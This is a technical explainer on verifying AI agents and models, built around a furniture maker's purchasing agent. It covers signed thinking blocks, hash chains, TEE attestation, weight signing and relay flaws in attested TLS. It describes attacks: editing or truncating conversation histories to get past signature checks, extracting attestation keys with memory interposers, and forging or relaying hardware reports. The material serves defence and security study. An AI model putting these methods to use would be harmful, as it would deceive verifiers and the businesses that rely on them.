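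A newer check covers order as well. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that the servers compare the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages with those in place when the thinking block was produced. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. If a conversation contains ten answers, each with a thinking block, and an attacker edits the director's message just before the fourth answer, blocks four to ten no longer match, and by default the servers return an error. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists reordered and removed turns as other causes. For some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, according to the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*.

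The check does not show that a history is complete. An attacker can remove the blocks that no longer match, or set an option that makes the servers drop them. Claude then answers from the altered history without its earlier reasoning. An attacker could also cut off the end of the conversation. If the director withdrew an approval after the sixth answer, a history that ends with that answer still contains six valid blocks but omits the withdrawal. As Anthropic describes it, the check compares content, not time, so a caller could also send the same history twice and continue it in two different ways. Text after the last block is unprotected because no later block covers it.

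Anthropic introduced the check to counter distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output without permission, and these gaps matter less for that purpose. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. If the user removes the block, there is no reasoning to extract.

The check also affects honest callers, who may edit a history to shorten it or remove a password. Signed blocks can also fail for technical reasons. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that on 23 January 2026, customers who moved conversations between cloud platforms got signature errors.

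The furniture maker can protect its own history with a chain of hashes. After each turn *k*, its software computes

*h*ₖ = Hash(*h*ₖ₋₁, turn *k*)

and stores the latest value where an attacker who can edit the history cannot reach it. Before the next request, it recomputes the chain. If anyone has changed, moved, inserted or removed a turn, even at the end, the result will differ from the stored value. The chain protects whatever the software originally recorded, including any hidden instructions in an invoice. It also gives the payment service no reason to trust an approval that appears only in a conversation.

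### When the attacker answers live

None of these checks stops an attacker who can reach the genuine agent during the check. Suppose the payment service opens a session for anyone who returns its nonce signed with the purchasing agent's key. An attacker requests a session, receives the nonce and passes it to the agent while posing as the payment service. The agent signs it, and the attacker returns the signature within a second. The payment service gives the attacker the session because the nonce is new, the signature is genuine and the clocks agree.

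Hardware evidence can have the same weakness. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has stolen the long-lived key that a service uses for its connections. When a client sends a new challenge, the attacker obtains fresh evidence for that key, reads the client's confidential request and forwards it to the genuine service. The client gets the correct answer and has no sign that anyone else read the request.

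## Can hardware prove which model and software are running?

If an intruder replaces the purchasing agent's software but leaves its key in place, the new software can still sign a fresh nonce correctly. To detect this, or to detect that the company hosting the weights has substituted a cheaper model, a verifier needs evidence from the machine itself that the machine's operator can't forge.

### A signature on the model's files

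Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains the method. A signing program hashes each of a model's files, including the weights and configuration, and signs the full list of files and hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then recompute the hashes and check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The check fails if any file has changed.

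A successful signature check proves that NVIDIA published these files and that nobody has altered them since. It does not prove that any particular service uses them, because a provider can download a signed model, verify it and then serve a different one. The machine can also be compromised even when the files are intact. The CNN report *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes attacks on the hardware that runs major AI models.

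### A signed report from the processor

Remote attestation provides evidence about a running program. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the program and usually encrypts its memory. Recent TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

Suppose the furniture maker runs its purchasing agent in a protected virtual machine at a cloud provider. The payment service can check it as follows:

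1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor and its firmware hash the software being loaded. The result is the measurement.
2. The agent creates a key pair inside the TEE.
3. The payment service sends a nonce.
4. The agent passes the processor a hash of the nonce and its new public key. The processor puts this hash in a report, together with the measurement and the firmware version, and signs the report with its attestation key.
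5. The payment service checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip's manufacturer.
6. It confirms that the report contains its own nonce and the agent's public key, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the measurement equals the value it expects.
7. If everything matches, it accepts the agent's public key.

The report is hard to forge because it is signed with the attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor derives this key from a secret held in its hardware and that the manufacturer certifies the key. If an operator edits the report, the signature no longer matches.

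When a machine loads several components one after another, it can combine their hashes in a chain, like the one for the turns of a conversation. Software can add to the chain but can't return it to an earlier value, so a malicious program can't remove its own hash after it loads.

The last step can release a secret instead of accepting a connection. The furniture maker could encrypt its agent's files and keep the decryption key on a separate server, which sends it only to a machine that passes the check. A thief who copies the disk can't read the files without the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives another reason for this arrangement: machines in a data centre start and stop constantly, so a lasting secret has to be kept somewhere several of them can reach.

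All of this depends on the expected measurement. If the payment service accepts that measurement from the furniture maker, a match shows that the software is the version the furniture maker named, but not that it is safe. An outside auditor can go further by inspecting the source code, building the program from it and comparing hashes, as long as the build gives the same result every time.

### What to hash in a language model

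For an ordinary program, the measurement covers the program's files. An AI agent has more parts, and someone can change its behaviour by altering a part that the measurement leaves out.

| Part of the agent | What an attacker could do if nobody measures it |
|---|---|
| Weights | load a cheaper or altered model |
| Adapters (small files of extra weights) | change the model's behaviour without touching the main weights |
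| Serving code | forward the questions to another model elsewhere |
| System prompt and tools | raise the payment limit or add a tool for sending email |
| Sampling settings | make the answers more random |

The agent's memory doesn't fit this scheme, because it changes with every invoice and nobody can know its correct hash in advance.

Model weights are so large that machines normally load them after the virtual machine has started. The launch measurement therefore covers a small loading program, which hashes the weights and stops if the hash is wrong. Proof of which weights are running depends on both the processor's measurement of the loader and the loader's check of the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a loader that hashes two gigabytes per second needs 70 seconds to check it.

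*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each layer of a large model separately. The loader then hashes the layer hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Several processors can share the work, and a change to any layer changes the final value. To prove that one layer belongs to a 96-layer model, the provider supplies at most seven other hashes.

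Even a legitimate compressed model has a different hash from the original. In a draft, Sharif proposes a signed record that links the two hashes and lists how much each layer's compressed weights differ from the originals. An unusually large error in one layer could point to tampering. Sharif also mentions research in which attackers planted harmful behaviour that appeared only after compression, with a success rate of 88.7%.

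Sharif also proposes that the provider sign every answer. A deployment record ties a signing key to the hash of the weights and to a hardware report, and the provider uses that key to sign each answer together with a hash of the question. This would give the furniture maker evidence that questioning a rented model can't provide, but only if the key never leaves the attested software. If the provider has a copy of the key elsewhere, it can use that copy to sign a cheaper model's answers. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the IETF in March 2026.

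### Models that run on graphics processors

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A TEE in the main processor doesn't protect weights once they have moved to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, which extends the protection to the GPU and lets it produce its own signed report.

The GPU's report covers the chip's identity, firmware version, driver state and security settings, according to Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software. It does not identify the model, so a verifier also needs the main processor's report, which covers the loader. Intel offers a service that checks the main processor's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and issues one signed token with the results. A payment service that accepts this token relies on Intel and NVIDIA to check the evidence as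 well as to build the chips.

Outsiders have had trouble examining the GPU part because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the design from scattered sources.

The protection appears to slow a model only slightly. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, estimate that a model in a TEE takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as an unprotected one, depending on the workload. They did not measure this on a confidential GPU, but they timed a small networking program with and without Intel's TDX. A session took 152.0 seconds inside TDX, about 12% longer than the 136.1 seconds it took outside.

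### A draft format for agents

If every cloud provider describes an agent in its own way, the payment service needs a separate program to read each provider's reports. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is an IETF standard for packaging such evidence, but it has no fields for AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes some, including a model identifier, a hash of the weights and architecture, a hash of the policy on what data the model may receive, the owner's identity and a list of interfaces the agent may call.

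One token can contain others. A token for the furniture maker's server could contain one for the purchasing agent, which contains one for the language model and another for a model that reads scanned invoices. A different company can sign each layer. The model's hash comes from the software underneath the agent, so a hijacked agent can't simply declare a hash of its choice. If any layer fails, the payment service has to reject the whole token unless its policy explicitly allows an exception.

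Hardware can confirm some of the proposed fields more fully than others. A machine can hash the weights in its memory, but another field is whether the training data came from Germany, and the verifier can't determine that from the weights and has to trust whoever signed the statement. For a rented model whose weights are secret, the token may carry only an identifier, which the verifier compares with a statement from the provider. The draft omits prompts and tools, which it leaves as possible later additions, so a token could match even if the purchasing agent's instructions contain a different payment limit.

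Messous, who works at Huawei, submitted the profile individually. It is a draft, not an IETF standard. The security considerations section is empty in the February 2026 version, which was due to expire that August.

### Different proofs for different parts

A purchasing agent that rents a model running on someone else's machine can attest its own software, but that attestation can't cover the model. Grigor and colleagues let each part of such a mixed system have its own kind of proof. Their concern was dishonest hosts, and they mention developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for profit.

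The VET framework starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and, for each one, the method and public key needed to check its output. The document's hash is the agent's identifier, so replacing the model or a tool creates a new identity. In one example, a trading agent uses a particular version of GPT-4o, with proofs from a notary, and a price service, with proofs from a committee of seven computers. A verifier checks the proof for every step and confirms that the steps fit together. The combined proof resists an attacker only if every component's proof does, so a corrupt committee could undermine it even if the notary is honest.

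The notary's method, called a Web Proof, works with existing model providers. The agent's host and the notary jointly open a TLS connection to the provider. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the encrypted exchange. The host can show a verifier the model's answer while hiding its own password, and it can't alter the answer without invalidating the proof.

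A simpler option is to send the traffic through a program in a TEE that signs what passes through it, but this program sees everything in plain text. Grigor and colleagues timed both with Claude Haiku 4.5 and short messages:

| Method | Time for one answer |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.80 s |
| Program in a TEE | 1.97 s |
| Web Proof, first message | 2.46 s |
| Web Proof, 32nd message | 6.61 s |

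The Web Proof slows down because the host resends a growing conversation each time. A few extra seconds hardly matter for paying an invoice.

The proof shows that the answer came from the provider's address, but the provider could have used different weights. Grigor and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. They also acknowledge that VET doesn't guarantee freshness, so a host can present an old proof again. A host can also choose which answers to show. For example, an intruder at the furniture maker could submit a doubtful invoice twenty times and show the payment service only the one answer that approved it, with a valid proof.

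### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the provider or the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it produces a mathematical proof that running the committed weights on the question gives that answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights.

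Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and columns. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying *A* and *B* the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps, but this test takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, that is 50 million steps instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. The verifier sees all three matrices, so this test alone keeps nothing secret. Zero-knowledge systems combine related shortcuts with commitments, and must also handle the parts of a model that are not matrix multiplications.

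Producing the proof is the slow part, because the provider has to rewrite the model as a huge set of equations and prove that its calculation satisfies them. Grigor and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that this takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as long as running the program. At that rate, a two-second answer would take between three minutes and five and a half hours to prove. For LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, they report that a proof takes about 15 seconds. The optimised systems they cite handled models about the size of GPT-2, from 2019. They therefore recommend these proofs for small models and tools within an agent, and hardware or notaries for the rest.

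Even if the proof took negligible computation to produce, it would identify only the weights and the calculation, so a thief with a copy of the weights could produce equally valid proofs.

### Attacks with a soldering iron

Hardware attestation takes far less computation, but it fails if an attacker can extract the attestation key. In 2025, two groups showed how to extract it by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. A third attack followed in September 2026.

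| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Method | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | under €50 | redirects memory addresses to reach protected data | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | records encrypted data on its way to and from memory | DDR5 |
| DDRop (2026) | under $200 | discards new data so that the processor reads old data | DDR5 |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. If the same data is stored at the same address twice, its encrypted form is the same both times. The attackers used this to watch Intel's own software sign something with a key that Intel had certified. Each signature of this type uses a new secret number *k*, which the software processes in small pieces, fetching a table entry for each one. The attackers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries, matched each fetch against it, and so recovered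 *k* piece by piece.

Once *k* is known, the private key *d* follows from school algebra. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k* (mod *n*)

where *h* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant. Rearranging gives

*d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to steal the key. With it, they could sign reports containing any measurement they liked, on a computer with no protection. Intel's certificates still listed the key as coming from a fully updated machine.

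An attacker can therefore run a different model on an ordinary computer, write the purchasing agent's measurement into a report, add the payment service's nonce and sign it. The report passes all seven steps of the check. A key server that relies on the same check would also send the attacker the agent's secrets. The attacker doesn't need access to the furniture maker's server, because a key from any genuine machine of the right type works, including a machine bought for the purpose.

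Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE while still passing attestation.

The attacks require access to the inside of a server, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes. Earlier work had priced the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible routes to the motherboard, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

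The DDRop attack can defeat attestation without stealing a key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attack's developers overwrote the stored launch measurement on an Intel TDX machine. The processor would then sign a genuine report containing a false measurement.

### Whose job is it to guard the server?

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both state that the company plans no fixes because SEV-SNP is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In its reply to Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors for additional protection against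 redirected addresses, and advises anyone relying on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected. NVIDIA also acknowledged TEE.fail, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers had stated this limit, but point out that many services use TEEs so that customers needn't trust the operator. A dishonest operator at one of their targets, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month in the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, could have extracted secrets and traded ahead of users undetected. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings, but it is little help to a payment service that accepts reports from any genuine chip, wherever it is.

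Replacing the memory encryption would require new processors, so Sakurai proposes checking who controls the machine. Each processor has a unique number, which appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the number of every machine in its buildings, and the verifier accepts a report only if the numbers match. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, since the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that machine's number. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips. Both rely on the cloud provider to keep attackers, including any on its own staff, away from the hardware.

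### The same software gives the same measurement

A genuine report can come from an unauthorised copy. Suppose a thief obtains the purchasing agent's virtual machine image and starts it on a rented server with a working TEE. The processor hashes the same software and gets the same measurement. It includes the payment service's new nonce in the report and signs the report with its own certified key. If the key server checks only the measurement, it sends the agent's private key to this copy too.

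The TEE stops the thief from reading the key or changing the agent's instructions without changing the measurement. But the thief still decides which invoices the copy receives and when it runs. An attacker could also intercept or relay the genuine agent's connection, because a measurement doesn't identify the machine at the other end.

A list of approved processor numbers would exclude the rented server but not a second instance that someone starts on the furniture maker's approved machine, because both the measurement and the processor number would be correct. To refuse that instance, the key server needs its own record of which instances the furniture maker has authorised and whether one of them has already received the key.

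## Does the hardware proof come from the machine at the other end of the connection?

Suppose the furniture maker's accounting program connects to the purchasing agent every morning and sends it new invoices and the passwords for suppliers' websites. The agent runs in a protected virtual machine at a cloud provider, so the accounting program requests a hardware report before it sends anything. It receives a valid report with a fresh nonce and the right measurement, which proves that a genuine processor somewhere is running the agent's software. But the passwords go to whichever machine holds the encryption keys for this connection, and that may be a different machine from the one in the report.

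This can happen in two ways. In a diversion, an attacker steers the connection to another machine that runs the same software. In a relay, the attacker's own computer answers the accounting program, fetches a report from the genuine agent and presents it as its own.

| | The accounting program is connected to | The report comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | the agent's machine | the agent's machine |
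| Diversion | another machine with the same measurement | that other machine |
| Relay | the attacker's computer | the agent's machine |

Diverting a connection to another machine does little harm if that machine keeps its data secret, so the attacker needs a machine whose protection they have already broken.

### Protocols that left out the server's name

Attested TLS protocols combine a TLS connection with remote attestation. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its name with a certificate. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard submitted to the IETF replace the certificate with hardware evidence. The TEE creates a temporary key pair, the hardware report covers the public key, and the server signs the handshake with the private key.

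Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed these protocols mathematically and found that the client learns which software the server runs but never verifies whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Someone who breaks into one TEE anywhere can use it against every connection of this kind. The IETF draft had added a nonce to keep the evidence fresh, but this doesn't prevent redirection, because the wrong machine can answer a nonce too.

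*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine. Sardar reported the problem to the IETF in February 2025. Later that year, TEE.fail showed how cheaply an attacker can obtain such a key.

The obvious fix is to keep the ordinary certificate and add the hardware evidence to it. An attacker who diverts the connection then also needs the private key for the furniture maker's certificate. Gu and colleagues point out that the two checks must rely on different keys. Several of the designs they compare use one long-lived key for both, so an attacker who steals that key can defeat both checks.

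Sardar (2025) distinguishes diverting a connection to a different data centre from diverting it within the same one. A certificate gives less protection against the second kind of diversion. If the furniture maker runs its agent on five servers that share a certificate, an attacker inside the data centre can still choose which server the accounting program reaches.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

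To prevent a relay, the report must contain something unique to this connection. The software can put it in the same field as the nonce. Many products fill this field during the TLS handshake so that the client can check the report before the connection is ready.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven candidate values with ProVerif, a program that assumes the cryptography is unbreakable and searches for ways to misuse the protocol. Relays were possible with every one. The CVE number is the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

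| Value in the report | Used in |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Separate nonce from the client | none named |
| "Early exporter", computed from the client's first message | none named |
| Server's public key | none named |
| Separate nonce and early exporter | none named |
| Separate nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design |
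| Separate nonce, public key and early exporter | an earlier version of the IETF draft |

Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. Cocos AI and Contrast run other people's software in TEEs. The prototype belonged to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association.

The property that the researchers tested is easy to write down. Suppose the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and the server produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*. The protocol is safe from relays if

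client accepts (*e*, *x*) and server produced (*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

If the report contains only a nonce, an attacker can forward the accounting program's nonce to the genuine agent and return the agent's report without stealing anything, as in the live attack on a signed nonce described earlier. The report passes every check, even though the attacker chose the encryption keys for the connection.

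Adding the server's public key makes this harder, because the attacker has to sign the handshake with the matching private key. Suppose the attacker has extracted that key from the agent's TEE. In the small Diffie–Hellman example from earlier, with *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, the accounting program chooses 3 and sends 10. The genuine agent would choose 7 and send 17, and both sides would compute the secret 14. Instead, the attacker chooses 9, sends 11 and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The accounting program and the attacker both compute the secret 20.

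The report contains the right nonce and the right public key. Neither depends on whether the secret is 14 or 20, so the accounting program accepts the report and sends the passwords to the attacker. The attacker can then open a separate connection to the agent and pass everything on, so the invoices are still ready by lunchtime as usual.

Sardar and colleagues grade the link between the report and the connection by which secret must match. At level 1 it is the Diffie–Hellman secret, at level 2 the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and at level 3 the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards. Each level includes the ones below it. They propose changing the message in which the server signs the handshake, which would reach level 2. They consider this insufficient because the client has not yet authenticated the server when the two sides derive the level 2 key. Level 3 may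 be impossible during the handshake, because its key depends on all the messages up to the end of the server's part, and by then the server has already sent its report.

### How much does the attacker have to steal?

The makers of Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that none of the products tested reached even level 1. They also argue that their protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, and that extracting it is difficult. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to extract each one while the client is still waiting. But they agree that a protocol shouldn't depend solely on the key staying inside the TEE.

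The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists three ways to extract the key: physical access to the server, side channels (such as timing or power use), and attacks that exploit how processors run instructions in advance. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, add cases that don't require breaking into the TEE. Someone outside the TEE may have supplied the key, or the virtual machine may have generated it from predictable random numbers, for example after being cloned or restored from an earlier state. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success.

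The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with the lower scores of several attacks on the hardware itself, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. But someone who extracts an attestation key with TEE.fail can forge any report, which is worse than relaying a genuine one.

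### Which products have been fixed

Sardar and colleagues first told a vendor about the relay in October 2025, and Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026, when there was still no patch. The National Vulnerability Database lists version 0.8.2 as vulnerable, but OSV's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists it as the fixed version. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two further flaws with severity scores of 9.1. One let the client accept a report from an AMD machine even if the field for the connection's value was empty.

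By September 2026, Sardar and colleagues considered two products still vulnerable, Contrast and Meta's Private Processing. Later that month, a new entry for Contrast appeared, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), whose title limits the problem to older versions. On 4 September, Privasys, another maker of confidential computing software, stopped using attestation during the handshake in two of its programs. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* and *CVE-2026-108269* (both 2026) give the first unaffected versions of two other Privasys programs.

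| Product | Vulnerable versions | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | 0.4.0 to 0.8.1 or 0.8.2 | no longer among those the researchers call vulnerable |
| Contrast | before 1.16.0 | fixed by updating |
| Privasys enclave-os-virtual | before tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 | fixed by updating |
| Privasys ra-tls-clients | before 0.5.0 | fixed by updating |
| Consortium's prototype | all | withdrawn in July |
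| Meta's Private Processing | original and updated designs | vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |

Meta has since issued a new version of its design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), dated 20 October 2026. Meta's system had already been through a thorough audit. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that compromised firmware could have reported a false version, and that Meta now checks the version against AMD's signed certificate. The auditors also found that the reports needed a guarantee of freshness, but they did not find the relay. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit used no formal methods, which are good at finding flaws like this one, where each step looks correct when examined separately.

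### Sending the report after the handshake

The researchers' main recommendation is to finish the TLS handshake first and attest afterwards. Both ends can then derive an extra value, called exported keying material, from the handshake's secrets. The agent puts this value and the client's nonce in its report, and the accounting program compares the value with its own. In the relay above, the accounting program has one connection to the attacker and the agent has another. These connections have different secrets, so the values differ and the check fails. The server has also shown its ordinary certificate before attestation, which guards against diversions.

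The accounting program has to hold back the passwords until the check succeeds, because the connection already works before then. The extra round trip also takes time. For this reason, Sardar once preferred attestation during the handshake, promising both high security and low delay in an abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference. Sardar and colleagues now argue that attestation at that stage complicates the handshake unnecessarily. A connection that stays open for hours needs new reports, so the software must be able to attest after the handshake anyway.

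As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but work on a formal proof was still under way. Attestation during the handshake had also seemed sound until someone modelled relay attacks.

### Tying the report to the key exchange

Gu and colleagues take a different approach with TLSLatch, which attests while the handshake is running and needs no changes to the application or its TLS software. The report contains a hash of the public value *Y* that the server sends for the Diffie–Hellman exchange:

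*b* = Hash(server role, group, *Y*)

The group is the set of numbers in which the two sides calculate. In the example, the agent's report would cover 17, but the accounting program received 11 from the attacker, so it rejects the report. If the attacker forwarded 17 unchanged, it couldn't compute the secret 14 without the agent's 7 and would see only encrypted traffic.

In TLSLatch, a program on the server creates reports only for values that a live connection on the same machine has sent. Otherwise an attacker could request a report for a value that no such connection had sent. A second program, on the client, lets the first handshake message through and holds everything else until it has verified the report. In tests with small requests, TLSLatch took 57–66% less time than a method that runs one TLS connection inside another.

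Researchers disagree about what the report must contain. Sardar and colleagues criticise a newer IETF draft because its reports include no secret shared by the two ends, which they consider necessary to prevent relays. TLSLatch includes only the public value, and Gu and colleagues' proof instead assumes that the matching private value never leaves the TEE. They also compare TLSLatch with TLS+RA, which uses the shared secret but requires modified TLS software, and find that both depend on protecting the server's private value for the current connection. TLSLatch is a large improvement over designs that rely on a long-lived key, which a thief can use for months, but a smaller one over Cocos AI, which already changes its key for every connection.

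When the purchasing agent asks for a payment, the agent opens the connection and the payment service needs the proof. Sardar and colleagues' models cover only servers that attest to clients, so their results do not settle this case. TLSLatch can attest both ends. It labels the client's value differently from the server's, so nobody can use a report about one in place of the other.

### Releasing a key only after attestation

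Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends completing attestation before setting up the connection it is meant to protect. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells software that works this way. The furniture maker's key server checks the agent's hardware report, then sends the agent a secret that the accounting program also has. The agent and the accounting program use this secret to authenticate their connection. An attacker who relays messages between them can't authenticate because they don't have the secret.

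This moves the problem to the point where the key server sends the secret. If the server encrypts the secret with a public key that the report doesn't cover, an attacker can relay the report and substitute their own public key. Even with the right public key, the method excludes only the machines that the key server's policy excludes. Van Lare writes that an impostor machine with identical software would not receive the secret because it could not attest. But a thief's copy on a rented server with a working TEE can attest, as described earlier, so it would receive the secret unless the key server also checks which machine it is.

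Van Lare's article was a response to headlines such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). It argues that the flaw lies in the protocol and that the hardware still does what its makers promise. This is true of the relay of a bare nonce and of diversions caused by a missing server name, since both protocols would be insecure even on perfect hardware. Designs that include the server's public key are a mixed case, because the protocol leaves the connection unprotected if the matching private key leaks, but the key would not leak from sound hardware running sound software.

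### Who manages the machine?

If attackers need physical access to a server to steal its keys, a verifier can protect itself by accepting only machines in guarded buildings, but the hardware report doesn't identify the building a machine is in. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) write in *DDRop* that someone can install their attack board in minutes, so it matters a great deal who can open the case.

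In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's scheme from the previous section, the organisation that manages a machine certifies its processor's unique number. When the organisation installs a server, it reads the number from evidence signed by the manufacturer. The certificate covers this number instead of the processor's attestation key because the key changes with every security update.

Checking the certificate added 5.2 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine, about a third as long as checking the hardware report itself. The organisation can also cancel a certificate immediately when it sells a server or finds that someone has tampered with it, while waiting for the manufacturer to do so may take longer.

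Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work almost the same way. The owner signs a certificate for a platform number that also appears in Intel's own certificate. Intel supplies the software, and any owner should be able to use it. The software covers only Intel's TEEs.

An AMD processor normally signs the report with a key derived from its own secrets. AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces that key. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed it keeps for one registered cloud provider, and the provider loads the key onto a particular machine. The key's certificate then shows which provider the report came from. According to Sakurai, AMD's documentation appears to reserve VLEK for cloud providers, so the furniture maker could not use it for a server in its own basement.

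Data Center Execution Assurance uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component separate from the TEE. The TPM can be a chip or software run by the cloud provider. The TEE's report authenticates the TPM's signing key, and a certificate from the provider shows that the TPM belongs to the provider. A software TPM takes about 300 milliseconds to produce a signed statement, and a chip takes about 550. The TPM also gives attackers another component to target, and researchers have extracted TPM keys without physical access.

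| Method | What shows who manages the machine | Whom or what the verifier must trust, besides the TEE's manufacturer | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | organisation's certificate for the processor's number | the organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | owner's certificate for Intel's platform number | the owner | Intel |
| VLEK | signing key that AMD assigns to a provider | the provider, and AMD's assignment of keys | AMD |
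| Data Center Execution Assurance | provider's certificate for a TPM | the provider and the TPM | protected virtual machines with a TPM |

None of these methods shows whether the organisation guards its machines well, and the verifier also needs the organisation's genuine public key. IETF participants have similarly asked how a verifier is supposed to learn which processor numbers are legitimate. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's answer is a public register run by several independent organisations. Its members may visit a data centre to confirm that a machine is there, and a majority must approve each new entry. The verifier then depends less on one company's word, but registering a machine takes far more work than signing a certificate.

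Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also protects against diversions and relays, because a diverted connection can only reach a machine in a guarded building and an attacker without physical access can't steal the keys needed for a relay. The argument about relays assumes that attackers can get keys only by physical means. Sardar and colleagues consider other routes realistic, including faults in the agent's own software, poor random numbers and keys that someone else supplied. The argument also requires the report to cover more than a nonce, because an attacker can relay a report that covers only a nonce without stealing a key.

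The argument about diversions assumes that every TEE with an approved measurement is equally trustworthy. This is reasonable if the accounting program only has to keep its passwords secret, but the furniture maker also needs the program to reach the furniture maker's own agent. A large cloud provider rents its guarded machines to anyone who pays, so a thief can run a copy of the agent with the right measurement on a processor with a certified number. Only the private key for the furniture maker's own certificate can then keep the accounting program from connecting to the copy, but a key server that checks only the measurement and the processor number would send the copy that key too.

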